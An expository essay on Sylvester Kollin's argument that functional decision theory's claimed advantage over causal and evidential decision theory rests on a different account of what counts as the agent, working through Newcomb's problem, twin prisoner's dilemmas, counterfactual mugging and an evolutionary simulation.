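# Kollin's argument that functional decision theory is not directly comparable to causal and evidential decision theory

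## The three theories and the claim that FDT outperforms its rivals

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most decision theorists accept that she should maximise expected utility. To do this, she assigns each possible outcome of an act a number for how much she values it (its utility), weights these numbers by probability, and chooses the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established answers. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) proposed a third, functional decision theory (FDT), and claimed that agents who follow it get more of what they want than those who follow CDT or EDT.

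Sylvester Kollin disputed the comparison behind the claim that FDT outperforms CDT and EDT in a post of 29 September 2022 on LessWrong, the forum where many of the ideas leading to FDT first appeared. Kollin argues that FDT rests on a different account of what an agent is, so comparing its recommendations and winnings with those of CDT and EDT tells us little.

### Three questions and three formulas

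A CDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, asks which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome. An EDT agent asks which act would be the best news if she learned she had taken it. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision procedure would cause the best outcome. In simple situations all three choose the same act. They choose differently when the agent's act correlates with something it does not cause. In this literature, that correlation usually arises because someone has predicted her act or reasons exactly as she does.

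*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein, gives the three theories in one notation. Let a be an act, s a state the world might be in, u(a, s) the utility of doing a in s, and P the agent's probabilities. Σ means the sum over all states.

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

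The bar in the first formula stands for conditioning. The agent supposes she has learned that she does a and adjusts her probability for everything that a is evidence about, including things that happened long before. The "do" in the second stands for intervening, an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. She draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, sets her act to a, recalculates the effects of that act, and leaves everything else unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a woman who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect she had a good reason (perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills). But she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead of the $100.

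In Newcomb's problem, this gap leads EDT and CDT agents to choose differently. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that the agent would take both. An EDT agent conditions on her act, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to her and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one. A CDT agent treats her act as an intervention, which cannot affect the prediction, so the probability that the opaque box is full is the same p whatever she does. One box is worth $1,000,000p to her and two are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she takes both. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as a dispute over whether rational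 choice aims at good news or at bringing about good outcomes, and reports no consensus after more than fifty years.

FDT also uses an intervention, but on the output of the agent's decision function rather than directly on her act. In the third formula this output is FDT(P, G), where the inputs P and G are her probabilities and her graph. Changing the output changes her act and anything else that depends on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048, will both show 7336 because both displays depend on the same sum, though neither causes the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down the display of a calculator in Paris, what he writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone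 is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

Both the agent's act and a competent predictor's forecast depend on the output of the agent's decision function. So in Newcomb's problem the FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. If the predictor instead based its forecast on the agent's eye colour, the forecast would not depend on the decision function, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes. Soares and Levinstein summarise the theory as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", and add in a note that FDT, like its rivals, recommends which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

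FDT requires an agent to consider what would follow if her decision function returned an output other than the one it actually returns. Logic fixes the function's output, so she is considering an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory general account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. For their worked cases, they supply a graph that already shows what depends on what.

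### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is the most important case for Kollin's argument. An agent and her twin must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without being able to communicate. They know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to represent utility and set the agent's payoffs as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
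|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent treats her twin's choice as fixed, since nothing she does can affect it. If q is her probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000q, and defecting is worth $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q), or $1,000,000q + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

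An EDT agent conditions on her own act. She would infer from cooperating that the twin cooperates too, which is worth $1,000,000, and from defecting that the twin also defects, which is worth $1,000, so she cooperates. The match need not be perfect for EDT to favour cooperation. If r is the probability that the twin's choice matches hers, cooperating is worth $1,000,000r and defecting $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r, so with these payoffs r need only exceed 0.5005.

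The FDT agent also compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates, but she reasons by intervention. The same function determines both twins' choices, so if she sets its output to "cooperate", both cooperate, and if she sets it to "defect", both defect. She treats the twin's act as another result of the output she is choosing, rather than treating her own act as evidence of what the twin is doing.

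### Updatelessness

FDT also differs from ordinary CDT in how an agent uses information she receives before she chooses. The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who can predict people's choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You knew nothing of the arrangement until now, and you will never meet Omega again.

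Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the expected value of being someone who refuses is zero. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An updateful agent revises her beliefs on seeing tails, evaluates her options using the revised beliefs, and refuses. An updateless agent also knows that the coin landed tails, but she uses the beliefs she held before the observation to choose the best policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. She pays because that policy prescribes paying on tails.

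Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) took counterfactual mugging as its first example and described a decision procedure with no explicit updating step, which later became known as updateless decision theory. CDT and EDT, as normally stated, are updateful. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that this makes their followers inconsistent, since they refuse Omega when asked but would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked early enough. An EDT agent would have to be asked before she learns how the coin fell, and a CDT agent before Omega takes the scan on which it bases its prediction, because only then can her commitment causally affect the prediction.

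The same article shows why whole policies matter, not just single acts judged from earlier beliefs. In its example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and is offered $10 or $20, but she gets nothing unless her answer matches the one she would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent who optimises each answer separately may settle on $10, because she expects that she would also have said $10 after the other result. An agent who chooses a whole policy, covering both results, always takes $20.

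FDT's formula makes it updateless. It treats an observation as an input to the decision function, so an observation changes which output the agent is setting but does not lead her to rule out the possibilities it seems to exclude. Yudkowsky and Soares demonstrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents, having updated, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. The FDT agent still considers the possibility that the second box is empty, since her output on seeing a full box helps determine whether she sees one. If she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,010 to her and two-boxing $11,000. The same reasoning leads her to pay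 Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy outright, but they set it aside because they think the difference shows up only in dilemmas with several agents.

### The case from performance

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for FDT, but they say that one gives the others their force, namely that FDT agents end up with more utility. They measure this by how much an agent could expect to get, on average, if she faced a dilemma repeatedly. The argument is hard to dismiss because decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want. If the correct theory reliably left its followers with less than some rival did, a loving parent would have reason not to teach it to her daughter.

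Before FDT, this standard could not decide between the two established theories. CDT agents do badly in Newcomb's problem, and EDT agents do badly in the smoking lesion, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Not smoking is therefore evidence that an agent lacks the lesion, but it does not prevent cancer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box in the first case and smoke in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that FDT recommends both choices with a single formula, because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion does not.

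In Parfit's hitchhiker, both older theories lose. An agent is stranded in the desert, and dying there would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, but cannot enforce the promise. Once in the city, a CDT agent would gain nothing by paying, and an EDT agent would regard being $1,000 poorer as bad news. Neither can sincerely promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver almost always takes her. If the driver errs one time in a hundred in either direction, the payer's average loss is $10,990 and the non-payer's is $990,000.

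Defenders of CDT have long replied that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that nobody should blame a rational agent for coming off worse. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems do reward irrationality. A predictor could reward only people who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and that would not show that choosing alphabetically is a good way to decide. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds to whether an agent will take one box, regardless of how the agent decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one. They also reject the defense that two-boxing always yields $1,000 more with the contents of the boxes held fixed. In their view, that defense presupposes CDT's way of imagining the alternatives, which holds the contents fixed while varying the act. FDT has its own version of the test, and one-boxing passes it.

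No decision theory can win in every problem, since someone can always design one that punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They write that FDT appears superior to both rivals in all such problems, and that they have not managed to construct one in which it loses. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. For example, suppose someone punishes whoever acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would. That agent can never win, even though the rule refers only to acts, and it is unclear how to build the matching problem for a CDT agent.

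### Eve, Carl and Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares make the kind of comparison Kollin objects to. They introduce three agents, Eve, Carl and Fiona, who follow the EDT, CDT and FDT formulas exactly. They then describe a problem, give each agent an accurate model of it, work out what each formula prescribes, and compare the agents' payoffs. Soares and Levinstein make much the same comparison, and both papers say that FDT agents "outperform" the others.

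In one of the shared cases, only Eve loses. She hears a rumour that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. Given the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so Eve pays. Carl and Fiona refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Soares works through the FDT agent's reasoning in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a published exchange about the second paper. A disposition to pay does not change the chance of termites, and it costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

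*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case in which Carl, who follows CDT, does worse than Fiona, who follows FDT. Death, a perfect predictor, has already fixed where he will look for his victim tomorrow. The victim can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, but surviving on Olympus is worth −$1 after the cost of the climb. Dying in either city is worth nothing, and dying on Olympus is worth $500 because the victim gets to talk with the gods. Carl treats Death's location as fixed, and wherever Death is, Olympus is worse than either city. He therefore goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. Fiona reasons that Death will be wherever she decides to go, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500. An EDT agent also climbs, but Soares and Levinstein hold that only FDT recommends the climb for the right reason.

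The 2017 paper uses blackmail as a case where Eve and Carl both lose. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Eve and Carl would pay $1,000 to save $1,000,000 once the program was running, so the blackmailer targets them. Fiona would refuse even after receiving the letter, so the blackmailer leaves her alone. Fiona would still refuse if the blackmailer had a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that she would pay, since refusing would then cost her $900 on average, while paying would cost $1,000.

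## Kollin's argument that FDT changes what counts as the agent

Kollin disputes what we can conclude from these comparisons, though not the calculations behind them. He thinks that when an FDT agent cooperates with her twin and a CDT agent defects, the difference comes from whom each agent counts as herself and has little to do with which theory has the better rule for choosing.

### Eight theories in a grid

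Kollin takes his framework from a conversation that Rob Bensinger published in 2021 as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. In it, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where FDT originated, explained their views to two philosophers from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of the researchers, Scott Garrabrant, sorted decision theories by whether the agent regards herself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether she evaluates her options by conditioning, like an EDT agent, or by intervening, like a CDT agent, and whether she is updateless or updateful.

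Kollin uses the term "agent ontology" for an account of what counts as the agent. On the physicalist ontology, the agent is one particular configuration of matter. On the algorithmic ontology, the agent is an algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, and everything running that algorithm is the same agent, at least for the purposes of choice.

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight theories. In the table, o is an outcome, a is an act and x is what the agent has observed. Act(x) is what her body is disposed to do on observing x, and D(x) is the output of her decision function for input x. The formulas are a reconstruction that extends Yudkowsky and Soares's notation to all eight theories, and Kollin's own notation may differ.

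| Agent | Beliefs | Method | Probability of outcome o | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object | Updateful | Conditioning | P(o ∣ x, Act(x) = a) | EDT |
| Physical object | Updateful | Intervening | P(o ∣ x, do(Act(x) = a)) | CDT |
| Physical object | Updateless | Conditioning | P(o ∣ Act(x) = a) | Updateless EDT |
| Physical object | Updateless | Intervening | P(o ∣ do(Act(x) = a)) | Updateless CDT |
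| Algorithm | Updateful | Conditioning | P(o ∣ x, D(x) = a) | Algorithmic EDT |
| Algorithm | Updateful | Intervening | P(o ∣ x, do(D(x) = a)) | TDT |
| Algorithm | Updateless | Conditioning | P(o ∣ D(x) = a) | Updateless algorithmic EDT |
| Algorithm | Updateless | Intervening | P(o ∣ do(D(x) = a)) | FDT |

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010 and later replaced it with FDT. Kollin classifies TDT as ordinary CDT for agents who are algorithms, and FDT as the updateless version of the same theory. On this view, subjunctive dependence is causal dependence with the agent taken to be an algorithm, and it adds no new principle of choice.

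Garrabrant presented the three questions side by side and said that the one about algorithms was central to FDT. Kollin thinks that only the other two, how to evaluate an option and which beliefs to use, belong to decision theory. He considers the question about algorithms a metaphysical one, about what an agent is, and wants us to settle it separately.

### The argument in steps

Kollin does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

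1. CDT and EDT, as philosophers normally state them, take the agent to be a physical object. FDT takes her to be an algorithm.
2. Every decision problem contains at least one agent.
3. So if we change our account of what an agent is, we change the decision problem, even if its written description stays the same.
4. To compare how well two theories do, we need a problem that both of them address, described in a way that does not already assume one account of the agent.
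5. We have no such neutral problems.
6. Therefore, directly comparing FDT's recommendations or winnings with those of CDT and EDT does not give us meaningful results.

The twins' case illustrates premise 3. If the agent is one physical person, the problem has four possible outcomes, because each twin might cooperate or defect whatever the other does. If the agent is an algorithm that both twins run, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. This reasoning requires all four outcomes to be possible, and an FDT agent thinks two of them are not.

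Premise 5 is more doubtful, and Kollin says little to defend it. We can describe two people in separate rooms, and count the money each leaves with, before deciding what an agent is. His argument also needs the claim that this description leaves out something essential to the problem, namely which outcomes the person choosing can bring about.

Kollin says that his argument applies whether agents choose single acts or whole policies. In his account, the FDT agent still chooses between cooperating and defecting, but she makes that choice for everything that runs her algorithm. He does not claim that FDT is advice about which algorithm to become.

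### What makes the twins cooperate

The grid shows that FDT recommends cooperating because it treats the agent as an algorithm, not because it is updateless. Neither twin learns anything relevant before choosing, so updating makes no difference. An updateless CDT agent who regards herself as a physical object still treats her twin's choice as fixed, and defects. A TDT agent updates but cooperates, because she sets the output of an algorithm that both twins run. Of the four theories that use interventions, only the two algorithmic ones recommend cooperating. All four that use conditioning recommend it.

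Kollin concludes that FDT and CDT differ only in their ontology in this case. They disagree about whether "you" includes your twin, and he does not see what we would learn about decision theory by observing that one answer leads to more money.

He made a related point two weeks earlier, on 15 September 2022, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. Even a CDT agent would cooperate with a perfect physical copy of herself if we counted two objects as one agent whenever they matched in every physical respect except location. Kollin does not regard this as a success for CDT. The smallest difference, such as a slight difference in the colour of their rooms, would make them two agents again, and they would defect.

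In the later post, he invents a deliberately bad ontology to make the same objection to FDT. In this ontology, an agent is her genetic material, so everyone with the same genes is the same agent. Combining it with CDT's way of evaluating options gives genetic decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, the twins count as one agent, whose only options are for both to cooperate or for both to defect, so she cooperates. By the standard Yudkowsky and Soares use, genetic decision theory outperforms CDT here, just as FDT does.

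Kollin thinks nobody should be impressed by this cooperation, because it follows entirely from assuming that an agent is her genes, which we have no reason to believe. He intends the example as a reductio ad absurdum. If good results in a decision problem were a reason to accept the ontology that produced them, we would have a reason to accept that an agent is her genes, which is absurd. The example works only because the genetic ontology is implausible, so it does not help him show that the algorithmic ontology is implausible too. One could also reply that real twins with the same genes often choose differently, which would cost a genetic decision theorist money.

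Kollin also draws a comparison with two hedonistic utilitarians, who agree that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering but disagree about which beings are conscious. If one believes fish can suffer and the other does not, they will disagree about fishing. We can't use their disagreement to judge whether utilitarianism is true or which of them has the better ethical theory, because they hold the same one. Kollin argues that updateless CDT and FDT are likewise the same theory combined with different views about what exists.

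The analogy fits the case of the identical twins, where the two theories apply the same rule, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act. A utilitarian deciding whether to go fishing needs to know whether fish suffer, even if that question falls outside ethics.

### Twins who are merely similar

Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the twins reason in the same way. In an earlier post, Kollin considers twins who reason in similar but not identical ways. Real agents cannot carry out FDT's calculations perfectly, so they approximate them, perhaps by random sampling or rules of thumb. Two agents will almost never do this in exactly the same way, so they run different algorithms. If one sets the output of her own algorithm to "cooperate", the other's output does not change. She is then in the same position as a CDT agent and gets $1,000 more by defecting.

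An agent who follows updateless algorithmic EDT does not have this problem. She conditions on her own output, which is still evidence about what a similar agent will do. As with ordinary EDT, she can cooperate even if the match is imperfect.

An FDT agent might reply that the other agent may be running exactly her algorithm. Let e be her probability that it is, and suppose that she treats the other's choice as fixed if it is not. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if the algorithms are the same and loses her $1,000 if they are not. On average, cooperating is better by $999,000e − $1,000(1 − e), or $1,000,000e − $1,000, so she should cooperate if e is above one in a thousand. Kollin accepts the principle but thinks that e would be too small, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a decision theory and any difference between two of them is enough to prevent cooperation.

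He also considers agents who run the ideal theory in simple cases and approximate it only in hard ones. This would help only if both agents drew the line between simple and hard cases in exactly the same place, because he identifies an algorithm with its complete table of recommendations. A commenter on the earlier post objected that this takes the rules too seriously. The commenter argued that people add logical facts to a causal graph to get a useful model of what happens when they decide, and that different agents may reasonably build different models. If so, an agent could sometimes represent two similar algorithms as one, and Kollin's estimate of e would be too strict.

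The difficulty affects the claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an FDT agent cooperates with a twin who may be running only a close approximation of her algorithm. Kollin found no explanation of why an approximation would be enough. The difficulty may also affect Newcomb's problem. A predictor who runs a perfect simulation of the agent is in effect an exact twin. If the predictor is just a good psychologist, Kollin thinks an FDT agent might take both boxes. But if the predictor models the agent's own imperfect reasoning, he sees a good case for taking one box, because the model then depends on that reasoning.

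Defenders of FDT have not settled when two algorithms are similar enough. In July 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* called this an unsolved problem and said that without a solution, an FDT agent would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the problem by counting two algorithms as equivalent when someone can construct the equivalence. An agent who follows this version starts with the act CDT recommends and then searches for such equivalences.

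Kollin finds it somewhat plausible that, on a reasonable ontology, an agent determines what her exact copies do. But he thinks ontology cannot settle the case of twins who are merely similar. He wants the agent to cooperate with them too, and he thinks this requires her to condition on her choice. This is a reason to prefer EDT's method to CDT's, and it belongs to decision theory rather than ontology.

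### The smoking lesion

Ontology can explain at most part of the disagreement between FDT and EDT, because within either ontology they still differ over whether to condition or intervene, and over whether to update. Kollin uses the smoking lesion to argue that ontology still matters to some of the comparisons in the FDT papers.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion that makes people love smoking also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

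They calculate what an EDT agent would do by relabeling their probabilities for Newcomb's problem. In the resulting model, everyone who smokes has the lesion and everyone who refrains lacks it. The EDT agent therefore refrains, because refraining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking $11,000, the same figures as for taking one box and taking two. A CDT agent knows that smoking will not change her chance of cancer, so she smokes and gains $1,000.

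An FDT agent also smokes, but her calculation differs slightly because the lesion affects what she wants and she does not know whether she has it. In the model, people without the lesion mildly dislike smoking and run the decision function on different preferences. If p is her probability of having the lesion, the function whose output she is setting controls her act with probability p, so smoking is better for her by $1,000p.

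Kollin asks what would happen if the EDT agent also regarded herself as an algorithm. The correlation between smoking and cancer comes from people who smoke for the usual reasons. If she smokes because her decision theory recommends it, she is not one of them, and her choice is no longer evidence that she has the lesion. Her probability of cancer, c, is then the same whichever action the algorithm outputs. Smoking is worth $1,000,000(1 − c) + $1,000 and refraining is worth $1,000,000(1 − c), so she smokes.

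So FDT does not outperform algorithmic EDT in this case. An FDT agent's graph contains an extra node for her decision function, but Kollin points out that this node describes how the world is arranged, and an EDT agent can use the same information. In another version of the case, the lesion also influences which decision theory people follow, so that being an evidentialist is correlated with getting cancer. Kollin sets that version aside as unfair and uninteresting.

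However, an EDT agent may reach the same result without changing her ontology. Ellery Eells's tickle defence, developed in the 1980s, assumes that the lesion influences her choice through a desire she can notice. Once she notices it, she has whatever evidence the desire provides about the lesion, and smoking adds none. She can reason this way while regarding herself as a physical object. In both arguments, her choice changes because she knows why she is smoking. The smoking lesion is therefore weak support for Kollin's claim about ontology, and he acknowledges the tickle defence as a qualification. In the earlier post, he calls the problem unpersuasive in any case, because an agent who does not meet the conditions of the defence has no real choice about whether to smoke.

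Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely much on this case either. They accept that the tickle defence works here and add that the problem is unfair to EDT agents, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that leads the agent to refrain would not exist. They advise philosophers to abandon the problem and use cases such as the termite letter instead.

Kollin's method does not explain away that case. Suppose the EDT agent who receives the letter regards herself as an algorithm but still updates. Outputting "pay" is still good news about her house, so she pays, as she would if she regarded herself as a physical object. A CDT agent refuses on the physicalist ontology and a TDT agent refuses on the algorithmic one, so EDT does worse than its causal counterpart on either ontology. Kollin mentions Troll Bridge, a logical analogue of the smoking lesion in which algorithmic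 EDT supposedly goes wrong and algorithmic CDT does not, though he is unsure what to conclude from it.

### One ontology at a time

Kollin proposes that we choose an ontology on independent grounds, place every decision theory within it, and only then compare what they recommend. On the algorithmic ontology, the fair comparison for FDT is with TDT. In counterfactual mugging, after seeing the coin land tails, the TDT agent refuses to pay Omega $100, while the FDT agent pays. Since both are algorithms and both intervene, their disagreement is entirely about updating. On the physicalist ontology, FDT becomes updateless CDT, and its disagreement with ordinary CDT is again about updating. Kollin concludes that anyone arguing for or against FDT over CDT should focus on whether to choose using the beliefs one held before an observation or after it.

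Kollin allows that the algorithmic ontology may be a better way to think about agents than the physicalist one. He thinks we can probably compare ontologies, and that some are more reasonable than others. Agency might be a high-level phenomenon, in which case a physical description could be too detailed to capture it, and an algorithmic one could leave out the irrelevant details. On the other hand, an agent who reasons about algorithms has to cope with uncertainty about logical facts, which is a practical reason to stay with physics. But Kollin rejects choosing between ontologies by comparing the winnings of decision theories.

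He adds that we can keep doing decision theory before the metaphysics is settled. He suggests that anyone undecided about ontology should treat updateless CDT and FDT as the same theory, with only superficial differences. But in the twin case updateless CDT recommends defecting and FDT recommends cooperating, and a participant who is undecided about ontology still has to do one or the other.

The advice is consistent if we treat a decision theory as a rule that gives a recommendation only when combined with an account of the agent. Updateless CDT and FDT are then the same rule with different accounts of the agent, just as Kollin's utilitarians share an ethical theory. But the rule alone doesn't tell anyone what to do, so a person who has to choose needs to assess the rule and the account together. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, already combines them.

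She could try to account for her uncertainty about which ontology is right. Suppose she gives the algorithmic ontology probability w and values a dollar equally on both. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if the algorithmic ontology is right and costs her $1,000 if the physicalist one is. The calculation is the same as for agents who might be running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate if w is above one in a thousand. But this calculation puts the expected payoffs from both ontologies on a single scale, and Kollin's argument relies on there being no common measure. If he allows the calculation, then theories can be meaningfully compared across ontologies, at least for deciding what to do. Otherwise, he needs to give her another way to choose.

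## Whether performance can show which account of the agent is right

Kollin expects a defender of FDT to reply that comparing two decision theories can be a way of comparing their ontologies. An account of what an agent is should meet certain criteria, the defender would say, and how agents behave can show whether it meets some of them. If FDT and CDT differ in the twins' case only because of their ontologies, then the case tests those ontologies.

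Kollin gives two answers. If we want an ontology whose agents do well, the test is too easy to pass, as genetic decision theory showed. If we want something else, we can check for it directly. Suppose we think an agent should see herself as determining what her exact copies do. We can see from the definitions that the algorithmic ontology implies this and the physicalist one does not, without working out anyone's payoff.

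A direct check works only if we already know what we want, and many people are surer that the twins should cooperate than they are of any principle that would explain why. They could start from that judgement and count it in favour of whichever ontology leads to cooperation. Kollin has some sympathy with this, though he thinks we can often tell whether an intuition concerns ontology or decision theory. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares instead want the twins to cooperate because cooperating gives them a better outcome.

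### Accuracy instead of winnings

A commenter on Kollin's post objected that we can observe whether two things choose alike. Anyone who grew up with an identical twin has seen the twin make different choices, so the commenter considered it a mistake to treat the pair as one agent. The commenter thought the same test counted against CDT, because a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem is "delusional" about having no copies.

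Kollin agreed that the genetic ontology is bad, which was the point of his example. The commenter had rejected it because it makes false predictions, without considering how much money anyone would win. Kollin thinks the debate about ontology should be about this kind of accuracy.

Another commenter described a case in which an agent does lose money by using the genetic ontology. Two players have the same genes but follow different decision theories. The genetic decision theorist cooperates, expecting the other player to do the same, and the other player defects. With the payoffs from the twins' case, she gets nothing and her opponent gets $1,001,000. The commenter asked whether TDT has a matching weakness. It has none when two agents run the same algorithm on the same input, because an algorithm cannot return two outputs for one input. A TDT agent can still lose if she is wrong about which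 algorithm her opponent is running. In both cases the loss comes from a false belief about the opponent, which someone could have corrected before the game.

Accuracy rules out the genetic ontology, but it may not decide between the other two. Kollin answered the charge of delusion by saying that a CDT agent could know that Omega has a literal copy of her in its brain and not care, because she cannot causally affect it. Likewise, she can be certain that her twin will choose as she does. She and an FDT agent would then make the same predictions about every pair of twins, and those predictions would always be correct. They disagree about what her twin would have done if she had chosen differently, which nobody observes.

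Elsewhere in the thread, Kollin says the algorithmic ontology is arguably more accurate, because an agent who accepts it will believe that she and her twin will make the same choice. But a physicalist can believe that too. Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of the algorithmic ontology, denies that a copy of him is him, and says that anyone who regards herself as an algorithm is making a substantive claim that needs its own defence.

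### Letting the theories compete

A third commenter suggested settling the matter with a simulated world, like Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents following each theory would repeatedly meet Omega, the police and drivers in the desert, to see which agents won.

The reply in the thread was that which theory does best overall depends on how often each problem comes up, unless one theory does at least as well as the others in every problem and better in some. One commenter noted that an agent who could always identify her problem could use whichever theory does best there, and would do better than anyone who stuck to a single theory. But the commenter thought this exposed a flaw in the whole comparison, since an agent who knows in advance what will happen has no real decision left to make.

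Kollin agreed that the mix of problems matters. He said FDT agents would come out ahead in a world with many counterfactual muggings, and behind in a world with many cases of Procreation, a problem from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might well not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position reasons that nothing he does now can affect his father's choice, so he has no children and lives a much better life.

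Suppose a miserable life is as bad as losing $44,550 (an invented figure), a fraction f of the problems are counterfactual muggings, and the rest are cases of Procreation. An FDT agent gains an average of $4,950 per mugging across both outcomes of the coin toss, and loses $44,550 in each case of Procreation. A CDT agent gains and loses nothing in either. The FDT agent's average lead per problem is $4,950f − $44,550(1 − f), which is positive only if f is above 0.9. She leads by $2,475 per problem if 95% are muggings, and trails by $4,950 if 80% are.

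The result also depends on whom we count. If we count only agents who have already seen the coin land tails, an FDT agent loses $100 in every mugging, and CDT agents do better whatever the mix. If we include people who never exist because their fathers chose not to have children, FDT agents might do better in Procreation. Schwarz argues more generally that an FDT agent's advantage depends on the environment and on how we measure success. For instance, an agent who can already see $1,000,000 in the second of two transparent boxes does better by following CDT.

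### FDT in an evolving population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, ran a competition much like the one the commenter proposed. In the first experiment, 10,000 agents played one-off prisoner's dilemmas. A third always defected, as CDT agents do; a third always cooperated; and a third followed FDT. Two cooperators got 7 points each, and two defectors got 4 each. If only one player defected, she got 10 and the other got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of her opponent's type, which was right 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds of random pairing, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% switched to a random type.

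The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When CDT agents started with a large majority, they kept a majority of about nine to one without mutation, but the FDT agents eventually took over when there was mutation.

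The payoffs explain how accurate the signal has to be. By cooperating, an FDT agent gains 3 points if her opponent is an FDT agent who has received the same signal, and loses 3 points otherwise, so she does better to cooperate only if the probability of a match is above one half. Suppose the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. If the signal's accuracy is p, the probability of a match is p² ÷ (p + (1 − p)/2), which is above one half when p is above about 0.64. In Topper's runs, FDT agents defected just like CDT agents when the accuracy was 0.6 or below, and came to dominate when it was about 0.65 or above.

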